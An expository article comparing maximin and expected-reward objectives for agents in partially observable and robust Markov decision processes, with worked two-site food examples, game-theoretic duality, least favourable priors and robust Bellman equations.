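# Maximin versus expected reward for agents that observe only part of their environment

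## The decision problem and the two objectives

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions. Many agents must choose actions whose results depend on facts they cannot see, and two rules for doing so have a long history. An agent that follows the expected-reward objective assigns a probability to each way the world might be and picks the plan with the highest average reward. An agent that follows the maximin objective ignores probabilities and picks the plan whose worst possible result is best.

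The two rules often recommend different plans. The expected-reward plan earns at least as much on average, provided the probabilities are right, while the maximin plan has the better worst-case reward. Statisticians and economists have argued since the mid-twentieth century about which a rational agent should want. The question now arises in biology too, where Marzen (2025), in *Resource-rational reinforcement learning and sensorimotor causal states, and resource-rational maximiners*, describes bacteria as approximate maximiners. Judging whether that is true of bacteria, or sensible for them, requires an exact definition of each rule.

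### Hidden states, observations and beliefs

The problem is usually described as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) brought the POMDP from operations research into artificial intelligence in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. Their opening example is a robot in a large office building. Its wheels sometimes slip, and its sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. It may be nearly sure that it is in the north-east corner of a floor without knowing whether that floor is the fourth or the seventh.

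A POMDP has these parts:

- a set of states $s$, each a full description of the world at one moment, which the agent never sees directly;
- a set of actions $a$;
- transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$, the chance that the world moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$;
- rewards $R(s,a)$, the average immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a set of observations $o$, with probabilities $O(s',a,o)$ of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

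"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. Some versions, including Marzen's, let the observation depend on the current state alone, but Kaelbling and colleagues point out that such variations add no expressive power. Rewards arrive over many steps, so the agent needs a way to add them up. The common choice is a discounted sum, in which a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The same sum describes an agent that does not care about delay but whose run has a probability $1-\gamma$ of ending at every step.

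Because the agent cannot see the state, its choices can depend only on its history, the record of what it has done and observed so far. A policy is a rule that says what to do, possibly at random, after each history. For a fixed number of steps, a policy without randomness can be drawn as a tree. The top node holds the first action, and a branch for each possible observation leads to the next action, and so on down the tree. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing the whole tree in advance, including parts the agent may never reach.

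Histories grow without limit, and an agent with probabilities can replace them by something smaller. It begins with a prior, the probabilities it assigns to the states before it observes anything. After each action and observation it revises them, and the result is its belief state $b$, a probability for every hidden state given everything observed and done so far. The revision is Bayes's rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

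The sum gives the probability of each state $s'$ after the action, before the observation is taken into account. The factor $O(s',a,o)$ then increases the weight of states that make the observation likely relative to the others, and the denominator rescales the total to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues work this through for a corridor of four cells, numbered from west to east, with the goal in cell 3. The agent can recognise the goal cell, but the other three look alike. Each move, east or west, succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a wall stops the agent at either end. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start in any of the three ordinary cells, moves east, and does not see the goal. Its belief is then 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450 for cells 1 to 4. Cell 1 has become less likely because an agent there would probably have moved on, while cell 4 has become more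 likely because an agent there would probably have hit the wall and stayed. If the agent moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief becomes 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. It is now fairly confident that it is at the eastern end, although its observations have only told it that it is not at the goal.

An agent that knows its full belief state cannot raise its expected reward by also remembering the actions and observations that led to it. Knowing only the most probable cell would not be enough. An agent that gives that cell a probability of 0.736 might do better to act differently from one that gives it 0.999, because the less certain agent has more to gain from a move that would reveal its location.

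That result holds only if the prior, the transition probabilities and the observation probabilities are all correct. Otherwise, the belief state does not match the true chances of being in each state. The method of Kaelbling and colleagues therefore starts from "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics". An agent with a poor prior can apply Bayes's rule correctly but will still be confident about the wrong things. An agent with no prior has a history but no belief state. Maximin is largely a proposal for these two kinds of agent.

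### The two objectives as formulas

Let $e$ stand for an environment, meaning whatever the agent neither knows nor controls: the starting state, say, or a complete table of transition probabilities. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the collection of environments under consideration. Each policy $\pi$ has a value in each environment, its expected discounted reward there:

$$V(\pi,e) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ \pi, e\Big]$$

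An agent with the expected-reward objective has a prior $\mu(e)$ over environments and solves

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \mu(e)\, V(\pi,e).$$

An agent with the maximin objective solves

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{e \in \mathcal{E}} V(\pi,e).$$

The inner minimum, $\min_e V(\pi,e)$, is the guarantee of policy $\pi$, meaning its lowest expected reward across the environments considered. The set of these environments, $\mathcal{E}$, is the agent's uncertainty set.

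Both formulas start from a list of a policy's values in each possible environment. Kaelbling and colleagues write out such a list for hidden starting states. The expected-reward agent takes a weighted average of the list, while the maximin agent takes the smallest entry. Everything used to compute the list, including the dynamics, the observations and the tree of contingent actions, can be the same for both agents.

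The prior does not appear in the maximin formula. If new evidence raises the probability of some environment from 0.8 to 0.99, the maximin agent's ranking of policies doesn't change, so long as the set $\mathcal{E}$ stays the same. The agent must still judge which environments belong in $\mathcal{E}$, and adding a single far-fetched one can change its choice completely, whereas an expected-reward agent can give that environment a tiny probability with little effect on its choice.

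The order of the two operations also matters. In "max min", the agent commits to a policy and is then evaluated in the worst environment for that policy. Swapping them gives $\min_e \max_\pi V(\pi,e)$, the reward of an agent that learns its environment before choosing the best policy for it, in the environment where that reward is lowest. This value is never lower than the maximin value and can be much higher.

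The maximin rule comes from the statistical decision theory of Abraham Wald, a mathematician who left Austria for the United States in 1938. Wald wanted to treat every statistical procedure as a decision with costs, and in a 1939 paper proposed choosing the procedure whose maximum risk is smallest when the statistician has no prior to work with. By Schneeweiss's account in *Abraham Wald* (2005), that paper already held the main ideas of the theory, five years before von Neumann and Morgenstern's book on games, although Harold Freeman's entry on Wald in the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences (2008) notes a disagreement over how much Wald owed to von Neumann's earlier paper of 1928. In 1945 Wald recast the problem as a game against Nature, and Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, quotes the cautious defence that Wald later gave: Nature does not really wish the statistician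 harm, but it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, then showed that such solutions exist under rather weak conditions. Wald counted losses where a POMDP counts rewards, so the original rule is a minimax, and it turns into maximin if loss is simply reward with the sign reversed. (Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's 1950 book, instead measured loss as the shortfall from the best act in each state. That gives a different rule, minimax regret.)

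### The two-site example

To illustrate the difference, suppose there is food at a site either to an agent's left or to its right, and the agent cannot see which. It can go left, go right or stay put. Going to the correct site gives a reward of 1, and going to the wrong one gives 0. Staying put gives 0.4 wherever the food is, perhaps because there is a little to eat on the spot.

The prior probability that the food is on the left is 0.8, and that it is on the right, 0.2. A sensor indicates the correct site with probability 0.75 wherever the food is. In POMDP terms, the two possible positions of the food are the hidden states and the sensor's reading is the observation. The agent makes only one decision, so discounting doesn't matter.

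Suppose for now that the sensor is switched off and that the agent has to pick one action outright, without tossing a coin.

| Action | Food on the left | Food on the right | Average under the prior | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Go right | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Stay put | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The expected-reward agent goes left, for an average reward of 0.8. The maximin agent stays, because staying guarantees 0.4, while going left or right could earn nothing. If the prior is accurate, staying earns half as much on average as going left. If the food is on the right, staying earns more, because going left earns nothing.

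In this example, no prior, however pessimistic, would make an expected-reward agent stay put as the maximin agent does. Whatever probability the agent puts on the left, the likelier of the two sites has a chance of at least 0.5, so going there averages at least 0.5, which beats the 0.4 from staying. This result depends on the ban on coin tosses, and lifting the ban changes the maximin answer. The example also shows how much the order of "max" and "min" can matter. An agent that knew where the food was would get 1 in either state, while the maximin agent can secure only 0.4 without knowing.

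### What the worst case ranges over

Much confusion about maximin comes from not specifying what "worst case" means. It can mean the worst single outcome, the worst hidden state, or the worst model of the environment, and an agent that guards against one does not necessarily guard against the others.

Judging a policy by its worst single outcome means assuming that every chance event goes against the agent, which is rarely useful. In the four-cell corridor, every move can misfire, so for every policy there is some run of bad luck in which the agent never reaches the goal. If only the goal gives a reward, all policies have the same worst outcome, and the rule ranks a sensible policy no higher than a silly one. The same problem arises in the two-site example if staying put gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, which keeps its average at 0.4. All three actions can then end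 in 0, so an agent that judges them by their worst single outcome has no reason to prefer any of them.

To find the worst hidden state, the agent calculates the average reward for each possible position of the food, then compares those averages. Staying put still guarantees an average of 0.4 when its reward is random, because the average is the same whichever side the food is on. The table uses this interpretation of the worst case.

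Considering the worst model makes sense when the agent is unsure of the probabilities themselves. Engineers study this problem as the robust Markov decision process, usually with states that the agent can see. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the uncertainty set as all the plausible transition probabilities, for instance all those consistent with some historical dataset. For example, the two-site agent might trust its prior but not know how reliably it can move, so that a journey fails, and brings no reward, with some unknown probability between 0.05 and 0.3. In the worst of these models, going left gives an average reward of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. That is still more than 0.4, so an agent that takes the worst case over models of its own movement, and averages over the position of the food, goes left. This agent also uses maximin, but it makes the opposite choice from the maximin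 agent in the table.

In the last two readings the agent still averages over chance. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes this explicit by defining the robust return of a policy as

$$\rho^{\pi}_{\mathcal{P}} = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \rho^{\pi}_{P},$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of models and $\rho^{\pi}_{P}$ is the ordinary expected return under the model $P$. The minimum sits outside the average. Wald's rule has the same structure. In a congress lecture, Wald (1950), in *Basic ideas of a general theory of statistical decision rules*, defined the risk of a procedure as its expected loss, plus the expected cost of collecting data, when a particular probability distribution is the true one. The maximum then runs over distributions. A statistician who follows Wald accepts that an unlucky sample will sometimes lead to a bad decision, and guards only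 against being in a world where bad decisions are common. It follows that a maximin agent of this kind is not averse to risk as such. It will take a gamble whose odds it knows, on the same terms as an expected-reward agent would.

Whoever sets out the problem decides what counts as chance and what counts as part of the unknown environment. If the 0.8 in the two-site example is a known frequency (food has landed on the left in four seasons out of five, and nothing about the process has changed), the landing of the food can be treated as a chance event. The uncertainty set then shrinks to a single environment, taking the minimum over it has no effect, and the maximin agent goes left, as the expected-reward agent does. If the 0.8 is only somebody's hunch, the maximin agent may prefer to leave it out, in which case it stays. The two agents choose differently in the table only because the expected-reward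 agent relies on the 0.8 and the maximin agent does not.

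## How each policy is computed

Under either objective, the agent must find the best of a very large number of policies. An agent that maximises expected reward has a belief state, so it can work backwards from the last step without listing every policy. A maximin agent has no single belief, so the usual method is to treat its choice as a game against an imaginary opponent, Nature, and solve the game.

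### Working backwards from beliefs

The belief state, which the agent updates by Bayes's rule after each step, contains everything in the history that is relevant to future reward. The agent can therefore treat the belief as the state of another decision problem, one whose state it always knows. Kaelbling and colleagues call this the belief MDP. The reward for action $a$ at belief $b$ is the ordinary reward averaged over the belief, $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$. The agent cannot increase this reward by choosing optimistic beliefs, because its beliefs follow from the model and the observations. If the model is correct, this average is the true expected reward.

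Let $V_t(b)$ be the highest expected reward the agent can get from belief $b$ with $t$ steps left. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V_t(b) = \max_{a}\Big[\sum_{s} b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid a,b)\,V_{t-1}(b_{a,o})\Big]$$

The first sum is the immediate reward. The second accounts for later rewards by multiplying the probability of each possible observation $o$ by the value of the belief $b_{a,o}$ that the agent would then hold. With no steps left the value is 0, so the agent can compute $V_1$, then $V_2$ from $V_1$, and so on. At each belief it takes the action that achieves the maximum. The agent needs no separate rule for when to gather information. An action that earns nothing now can still achieve the maximum if it brings informative observations, because the agent can earn more from beliefs that are closer to certainty.

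In the two-site example, the agent reads its sensor once and then makes one move. If the probability of food on the left is $q$ when it moves, its best expected reward is $V_1(q) = \max(q,\ 1-q,\ 0.4)$, where the terms are the expected rewards for going left, going right and staying. Starting from the prior of 0.8, the sensor reads "left" with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, which raises the probability of food on the left to 0.6/0.65, or 0.923. It reads "right" with probability 0.35, which lowers that probability to 0.2/0.35, or 0.571. Both are above one half, so the agent goes left whatever the reading. A reading of "right" doesn't change the move because it is only three times as likely when the food is on the right as when it is on the left, while the prior favours the left by four to one. The agent's expected reward is therefore 0.65 × 0.923 + 0.35 × 0.571 = 0.8, the same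 as without the sensor.

### Why exact solutions are hard

Even with two hidden states there are infinitely many beliefs, so a computer cannot calculate $V_t$ for each one separately. For a finite number of steps, it can instead store $V_t$ exactly as a finite list of policy trees. The expected reward of a fixed tree is the average of its values in each state, weighted by the belief, so its graph against the belief is a straight line, or a flat plane when there are more states. $V_t$ is the highest of these lines or planes at each belief, so the computer can drop any tree whose line or plane is never the highest.

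The list can still be enormous. With two actions and two observations, there are 2 one-step trees, 8 two-step trees, 128 three-step trees, 32,768 four-step trees and more than two billion five-step trees. Kaelbling and colleagues report that most trees are usually useless, but in some problems nearly all of them could matter.

*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) reviews why planning is hard when an agent observes only part of its environment. The number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Replacing histories with a fine grid of beliefs doesn't help in general, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of states. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that exact planning is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited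 time.

Even a nearly optimal policy can be hard to compute. In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011), Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk showed that no fast algorithm can guarantee a policy within a fixed fraction of the optimum for every POMDP, unless classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same. This result concerns the hardest cases, and Lusena and colleagues stress that existing algorithms are fast and accurate on many others. In one well-known maze, an agent can act optimally with a single bit of memory.

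Planning also becomes easier when the observations are informative enough. Dobson and colleagues require a rule for guessing the state from the current observation that is right with probability at least $\rho$ in every state. "Believe the sensor" is such a rule in the two-site example, with $\rho$ = 0.75. With five separate readings of that quality, the chance that all are wrong is about one in a thousand. An agent in a longer problem can therefore plan almost optimally by remembering a short stretch of history, together with a probability for when its guess was last right. For any fixed $\rho$, the computing time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential. The best guessing rule has the highest chance of being right in its worst state, so finding it is a small maximin problem. Dobson and colleagues solve it by linear programming, which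 also works for maximin policies in general.

### Maximin as a game against Nature

If there are finitely many deterministic policies and environments, the policies' values can be written in a table with a row for each policy and a column for each environment. The entry $a_{ij}$ is the expected reward of policy $i$ in environment $j$. To find the minimum, we imagine a zero-sum game in which the agent picks a row, an opponent called Nature picks a column, and the agent gains the entry while Nature loses the same amount.

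The agent may pick its row at random, with probability $y_i$ for row $i$. von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, writes the agent's problem as a linear programme, meaning the maximisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints:

$$\text{maximise } u \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i y_i\,a_{ij} \ge u \ \text{ for every } j, \qquad \sum_i y_i = 1,\quad y_i \ge 0.$$

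Each environment has one constraint, and together the constraints ensure that the agent's reward is at least $u$ in every environment. The largest possible $u$ is therefore the highest reward the agent can guarantee.

Nature has a programme of its own, in which $x_j$ is the probability of picking column $j$:

$$\text{minimise } v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j \le v \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_j x_j = 1,\quad x_j \ge 0.$$

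The numbers $x_j$ form a prior over the environments. For a given prior, the smallest permitted $v$ is the highest average reward that any policy can achieve under it. Nature therefore chooses the prior that leaves an expected-reward agent worst off, even if the agent knows the prior and responds optimally.

A guarantee can never exceed one of these averages. A policy that earns at least $u$ in every environment averages at least $u$ under any prior, while no policy averages more than $v$ under the prior $x$, so $u \le v$. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, the largest $u$ and the smallest $v$ are equal:

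$$\max_{y}\min_{x}\ \sum_{i,j} y_i\,a_{ij}\,x_j \;=\; \min_{x}\max_{y}\ \sum_{i,j} y_i\,a_{ij}\,x_j.$$

As von Stengel explains, the two programmes are duals of each other, and dual programmes have the same optimal value whenever both have feasible solutions. This connection is almost as old as linear programming. When George Dantzig explained his early ideas on the subject to von Neumann in October 1947, von Neumann responded with a lecture on duality.

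With the sensor off, the two-site agent chooses probabilities $y_L$, $y_R$ and $y_S$ for going left, going right and staying. It maximises the guarantee $u$ subject to $y_L + 0.4\,y_S \ge u$ and $y_R + 0.4\,y_S \ge u$. Adding these constraints gives $2u \le 1 - 0.2\,y_S$, so any chance of staying lowers the limit on $u$. The best guarantee is 0.5, which the agent gets by tossing a fair coin between the sites. Staying, the maximin choice when the agent had to pick a single action, guarantees only 0.4. Nature's programme gives the same answer. If the left site has probability $q$, the agent's best average reward is $\max(q,\ 1-q,\ 0.4)$, which has its minimum of 0.5 at $q = 0.5$.

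An expected-reward agent never needs to randomise. Under a fixed prior, a randomised policy earns an average of what the policies it mixes would earn, so it cannot beat the best of them. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) proves this for decision problems in general. A maximin agent may need to randomise, because a mixture can guarantee a higher expected reward than any policy in it. For example, going left and going right each guarantee 0, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them guarantees an expected reward of 1/2 wherever the food is. A maximin agent never has to mix more deterministic policies than there are environments.

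For problems with many steps, the agent's programme has a variable for every policy tree, so the earlier five-step problem needs more than two billion variables. A maximin agent can avoid listing every tree by working backwards with its own Bellman equation, but only if the uncertainty set has a special form.

A maximin agent can still learn as it acts, because each tree already contains a response to every observation. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives an example equivalent to a repeated two-site problem with no sensor and no option of staying. The food is always at the same site, the agent returns to its starting point after each visit, and each visit reveals whether it chose correctly. The best policy that ignores the past tosses a fair coin on every trip. A better policy tosses the coin once, then always goes to the site that the first trip showed to be right. With a discount factor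 of 0.9, using what the first trip revealed raises the guarantee from 2.37 to 4.29.

### The least favourable prior

The prior that solves Nature's programme is the least favourable prior, the one under which the best achievable expected reward is lowest. Every maximin policy maximises expected reward under this prior. To see why, let $u^*$ be the common value of the two programmes. A maximin policy earns at least $u^*$ in every environment, so it averages at least $u^*$ under the least favourable prior. No policy averages more than $u^*$ under that prior, so a maximin policy averages exactly $u^*$, the highest possible value.

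The maximin policy therefore earns exactly $u^*$ in every environment that has positive probability under the least favourable prior. If it earned more in one of them, its average under that prior would be above $u^*$. This is why the agent in the two-site problem earns the same whichever side the food is on.

When the agent can toss a coin, its maximin choice is optimal for at least one prior, unlike staying put, which was optimal for none. More generally, under suitable conditions, every undominated policy is optimal for some prior. An observer who sees a maximin agent make a single choice may therefore be unable to distinguish it from an expected-reward agent with pessimistic beliefs.

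As Lim and Park (2026) point out in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, though, the least favourable prior is not a belief. An ordinary prior describes what the agent thinks about the world, and the agent can carry it from one decision to another, whereas the least favourable prior depends on the rewards and the available policies. Suppose food on the right becomes twice as nourishing, so that finding it there brings a reward of 2. With the sensor off, the maximin agent now goes left with probability 2/3 and earns 2/3 on average wherever the food is. The least favourable prior's probability that the food is on the left rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although the agent has learned nothing new about its location.

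A policy that is optimal under this prior is not always a maximin policy. In the original problem without the sensor, always going left averages 0.5 under the even prior, the same as flipping the coin, but its guarantee is 0. The agent still has to solve its own programme to find the right mixture.

### The two-site example with the sensor

With the sensor on, the agent has nine deterministic policies, because it can choose any of the three actions for each of the two readings. The table compares some of them with the coin toss.

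| Policy | Food on the left | Food on the right | Average if the chance of left is 0.8 | Average if the chance of left is 0.2 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Follow the sensor | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Go left if the sensor reads "left", otherwise stay | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.3 |
| Toss a fair coin between the sites | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
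| Stay put | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The maximin agent follows the sensor, which guarantees 0.75. No policy guarantees more, since a policy cannot guarantee more than it averages under any one prior. Under the even prior, no policy averages more than 0.75, because the likelier site has a probability of 0.75 after either reading.

If the prior of 0.8 is right, the expected-reward agent earns 0.8 by always going left, and the maximin agent earns 0.75, which is 0.05 less. If the true chance of left is 0.2, always going left earns only 0.2, while following the sensor still earns 0.75. The two policies earn the same when the true chance is 0.75, so an agent with a prior of 0.8 does worse by ignoring the sensor if its prior is too high by more than 0.05. The maximin agent gives up little here because the sensor is good and the prior is not much stronger. Without the sensor, it gives up 0.3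 by tossing a coin, and with the sensor but a correct prior of 0.99, it gives up 0.24.

The two agents sometimes choose the same policy. Following the sensor averages 0.75 whatever the prior. If $q$ is the prior probability of left, always going left averages $q$ and always going right averages $1-q$, so neither beats the sensor when $q$ is between 0.25 and 0.75. Policies that stay put after one of the readings are never the best. For example, the policy in the third row of the table averages $0.3 + 0.55q$, which does not reach 0.75 until $q$ is about 0.82, and by then always going left is better. Following the sensor therefore maximises expected reward for every prior from 0.25 to 0.75, so an expected-reward agent with a prior of 0.7 would do the same as the maximin agent. All of these priors are least favourable, because the best average under each is 0.75 and no prior makes it lower.

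The maximin agent doesn't need to randomise here only because the sensor is equally reliable on both sides. If the sensor were instead right with probability 0.9 when the food is on the left and 0.6 when it is on the right, always following it would guarantee an average reward of only 0.6. The agent does better to go right whenever the sensor reads "right", and to go right with probability 3/13 when it reads "left". It then earns 9/13, or about 0.69, on average in both states. The least favourable prior gives the left a probability of 4/13, and under it no policy averages more than 9/13. Most problems have some similar asymmetry, so maximin policies usually randomise.

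### When randomising gives no protection

The coin protects the agent only if the food's position cannot depend on how the coin lands. In von Stengel's account of a zero-sum game, each player may know the other's probabilities but not the action drawn. Grünwald and Dawid likewise assume that Nature's move does not depend on the agent's choice.

If Nature moves after seeing the coin, it can choose a different worst case for each result. The guarantee of a randomised policy is then

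$$\sum_i y_i \min_j a_{ij} \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \min_j \sum_i y_i\,a_{ij}.$$

The expression on the left is an average of the separate guarantees, so it cannot exceed the best of them. With the sensor off, a coin toss between the two sites guarantees 0, and the agent's best choice is again to stay put for 0.4. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) describes Wald's game in this harsher form, with a malevolent Nature that sees the chosen action and then picks the worst outcome. This model may well fit prey that can see its pursuer coming and react to the pursuer's choice, but it does not fit a patch of food that is already in place.

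An agent can also lose the benefit of the coin because of how it evaluates gambles. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (Akita and Nakamura, 2025) considers someone who knows little about the weather abroad and tosses a coin to choose between a bet on the temperature in Athens and a bet on the temperature in Beijing. Either way, this person ends up holding a bet with unknown odds. In the paper's model, the coin therefore gives no protection if it is tossed before the state of the world is settled, though it can if it is tossed afterwards. The formula for the earlier toss takes the minimum for each bet separately and then averages, just as if Nature could see the coin. But the weather cannot react to a coin, so this person gets no protection only because they imagine the result of the toss before taking the worst case.

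The same difficulty arises if the agent is free to reconsider. If the two-site agent's coin toss selects left, going left guarantees 0, staying guarantees 0.4, and tossing again guarantees 0.5. An agent that recalculates will therefore toss again, and it will have the same reason to do so after every toss. It has to commit to the result to benefit from the coin.

Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested people's choices in a similar problem. Participants could bet on white, with a known 49% chance of winning, or on green or yellow, whose proportions in a second urn were unknown. Howard Raiffa had pointed out in 1961 that choosing between green and yellow by tossing a fair coin gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, which is better than betting on white. Some groups could choose this as a ready-made option, in which a third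 party tossed the coin after the draw and the experimenter carried out the bet. Other groups could only imagine a coin and then place the bet themselves.

Some participants also watched two short videos. One explained that the coin gives a 50% chance of winning whichever colour the ball is, and the other that the chance of winning is unknown once the coin has landed. Among those who saw both, 23% bet on white when the ready-made coin was available and 58% did so when it was not. Each group had fewer than 65 people, and Kuzmics and colleagues chose this comparison only after seeing the data. Still, the gap is large, and we would expect it if many people like the protection of a coin but do not trust themselves to abide by the result.

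## Taking the worst case over a set of environments

A maximin agent can work backwards instead of listing every policy tree, but only if its uncertainty set has the right form. The robust Markov decision process, in which the worst case is taken over transition probabilities, illustrates that form.

### The robust Bellman equation

Suppose for now that the agent sees the state but knows only that the true model $P$ lies in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$. If the agent estimates the transition probabilities from data, it can use statistics to decide how large to make the set. As *Robust Markov Decision Processes* notes, if the agent's method produces a set that contains the true model with probability 95%, then with at least that probability the robust policy will earn no less than its computed guarantee.

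The set has the right form if it is rectangular, meaning that nature can choose the transition probabilities out of each state separately. Any combination of permitted choices must then be a permitted model, so that $\mathcal{P}$ is a product of smaller sets $\mathcal{P}_s$, one for each state. (The name comes from the rectangle in the plane, where any permitted $x$ can go with any permitted $y$.) The highest guarantee $v(s)$ that a policy can get from state $s$ by looking only at the current state then satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

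$$v(s) = \max_{\pi_s}\ \min_{P_s \in \mathcal{P}_s}\ \sum_a \pi_s(a)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_s(a,s')\,v(s')\Big]$$

Here $\pi_s(a)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The only new element is the minimum. Once the agent has fixed its policy, finding this minimum is an ordinary decision problem, in which the actions at state $s$ are the members of $\mathcal{P}_s$ and the reward is the agent's loss. The agent can compute $v$ by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ about 22 rounds are enough to make it ten times smaller.

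*Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves two further results when the set is also compact and convex, where convex means that any average of two permitted models is also permitted. First, a policy cannot get a higher guarantee by remembering the past. Second, the robust policy is an ordinary optimal policy under some worst-case model, which corresponds to the least favourable prior.

Requiring the uncertainty set to be convex can greatly lower the agent's guarantee. In the repeated two-site problem, where the food is always at the same site, learning from the first trip raised the guarantee from 2.37 to 4.29. The uncertainty set contains just two models, "always left" and "always right". A convex set must also contain the models in between, in which the food is placed independently on each trip, with a fixed probability of being on the left. The worst case is then a probability of one half,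 where the first trip gives no information about the second, so the guarantee falls back to 2.37.

Many authors assume a stronger form of rectangularity, in which nature chooses separately for each action as well as for each state. Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets*, point out that this amounts to letting nature choose after seeing the action. Randomising again gives the agent no protection, so the agent never needs to do it, and the computation is easier.

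Asadi and colleagues study policy iteration, which finds the worst model for the current policy, improves the policy against that model, and repeats. For a fixed discount factor, they prove that the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions. Finding the worst model is also efficient when the set limits either the total deviation from the estimated probabilities or the largest single deviation. If the set limits the Euclidean distance instead, computing the exact value is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots reaches a given whole number, a problem that Asadi and colleagues say has been open since 1976.

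### When the uncertainties are linked

Suppose the two-site agent makes two trips a day, and the food always switches sides between morning and evening. The agent can choose a side by coin toss in the morning, see whether it finds food, and then know where to go in the evening. Without discounting, this guarantees an expected reward of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. A rectangular set would allow either evening side after either morning side, which would lower the best guarantee to 1. The robust Bellman equation also gives 1, because it takes a separate minimum for the evening and ignores the link between the two sides.

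Without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case reward of a single fixed policy can be very hard. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives a proof that we can picture as a journey. A traveller moves along one-way roads between $n$ towns and earns 1 on every visit home. Nature sets the chance of taking each road so as to delay each return home, but the chances of entering any town must add up to 1, just as the chances of leaving it do. This condition links all the towns and keeps the average time between visits home to at most $n$ steps. The reward reaches its lowest conceivable value only if every return takes exactly $n$ steps, which is possible only if the roads allow a tour that visits each town once. A fast way to compute the worst case would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether such a tour exists, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

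Links of this kind are common. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. Its chance of receiving a command at a given position is $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2$, where the weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ are known for that position and the reliabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are unknown but the same everywhere. The usual method estimates a separate interval for each transition probability. The resulting set of models is rectangular, but it includes models in which the same channel works well in one place and badly in another.

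Schnitzer and colleagues work out which pairs of reliabilities are consistent with all the intervals at once. This gives a smaller set that is no longer rectangular, so they enclose it in a series of slightly larger sets that a computer can handle. They prove that the resulting guarantees still hold in the true environment with the chosen level of confidence. Their uncertainty estimates were substantially tighter than the interval method's on a range of standard test problems.

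### Adding hidden states

A POMDP agent needs exact probabilities to update its belief state. Suppose the two-site agent trusts its prior of 0.8 but knows only that its sensor is correct with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. After the sensor reads "right", the probability that the food is on the left is 0.73 if the sensor's reliability is 0.6, and 0.31 if it is 0.9. The agent no longer has a single belief, and the better move is left under the first of these beliefs but right under the second.

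Osogami (2015), in *Robust partially observable Markov decision process*, gave a way to plan in this situation. The uncertainty set contains the possible joint probabilities $p$ of the next state and observation, separately for each state and action. The robust Bellman equation then runs over beliefs:

$$V_t(b) = \max_a\ \min_{p}\ \sum_s b(s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s',o} p(s',o \mid s,a)\,V_{t-1}\big(b^{p}_{a,o}\big)\Big]$$

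Nature's choice of $p$ determines both how likely each observation is and the belief $b^{p}_{a,o}$ that should follow from it. Osogami's agent updates its belief as if the worst-case $p$ were true. In the sensor example, the worst case is any reliability between 0.6 and 0.8, which leaves the left at least as likely as the right even after a reading of "right". The agent therefore goes left whatever the reading, which guarantees 0.8. Like the least favourable prior, its belief is used to compute a policy and need not match what the evidence supports.

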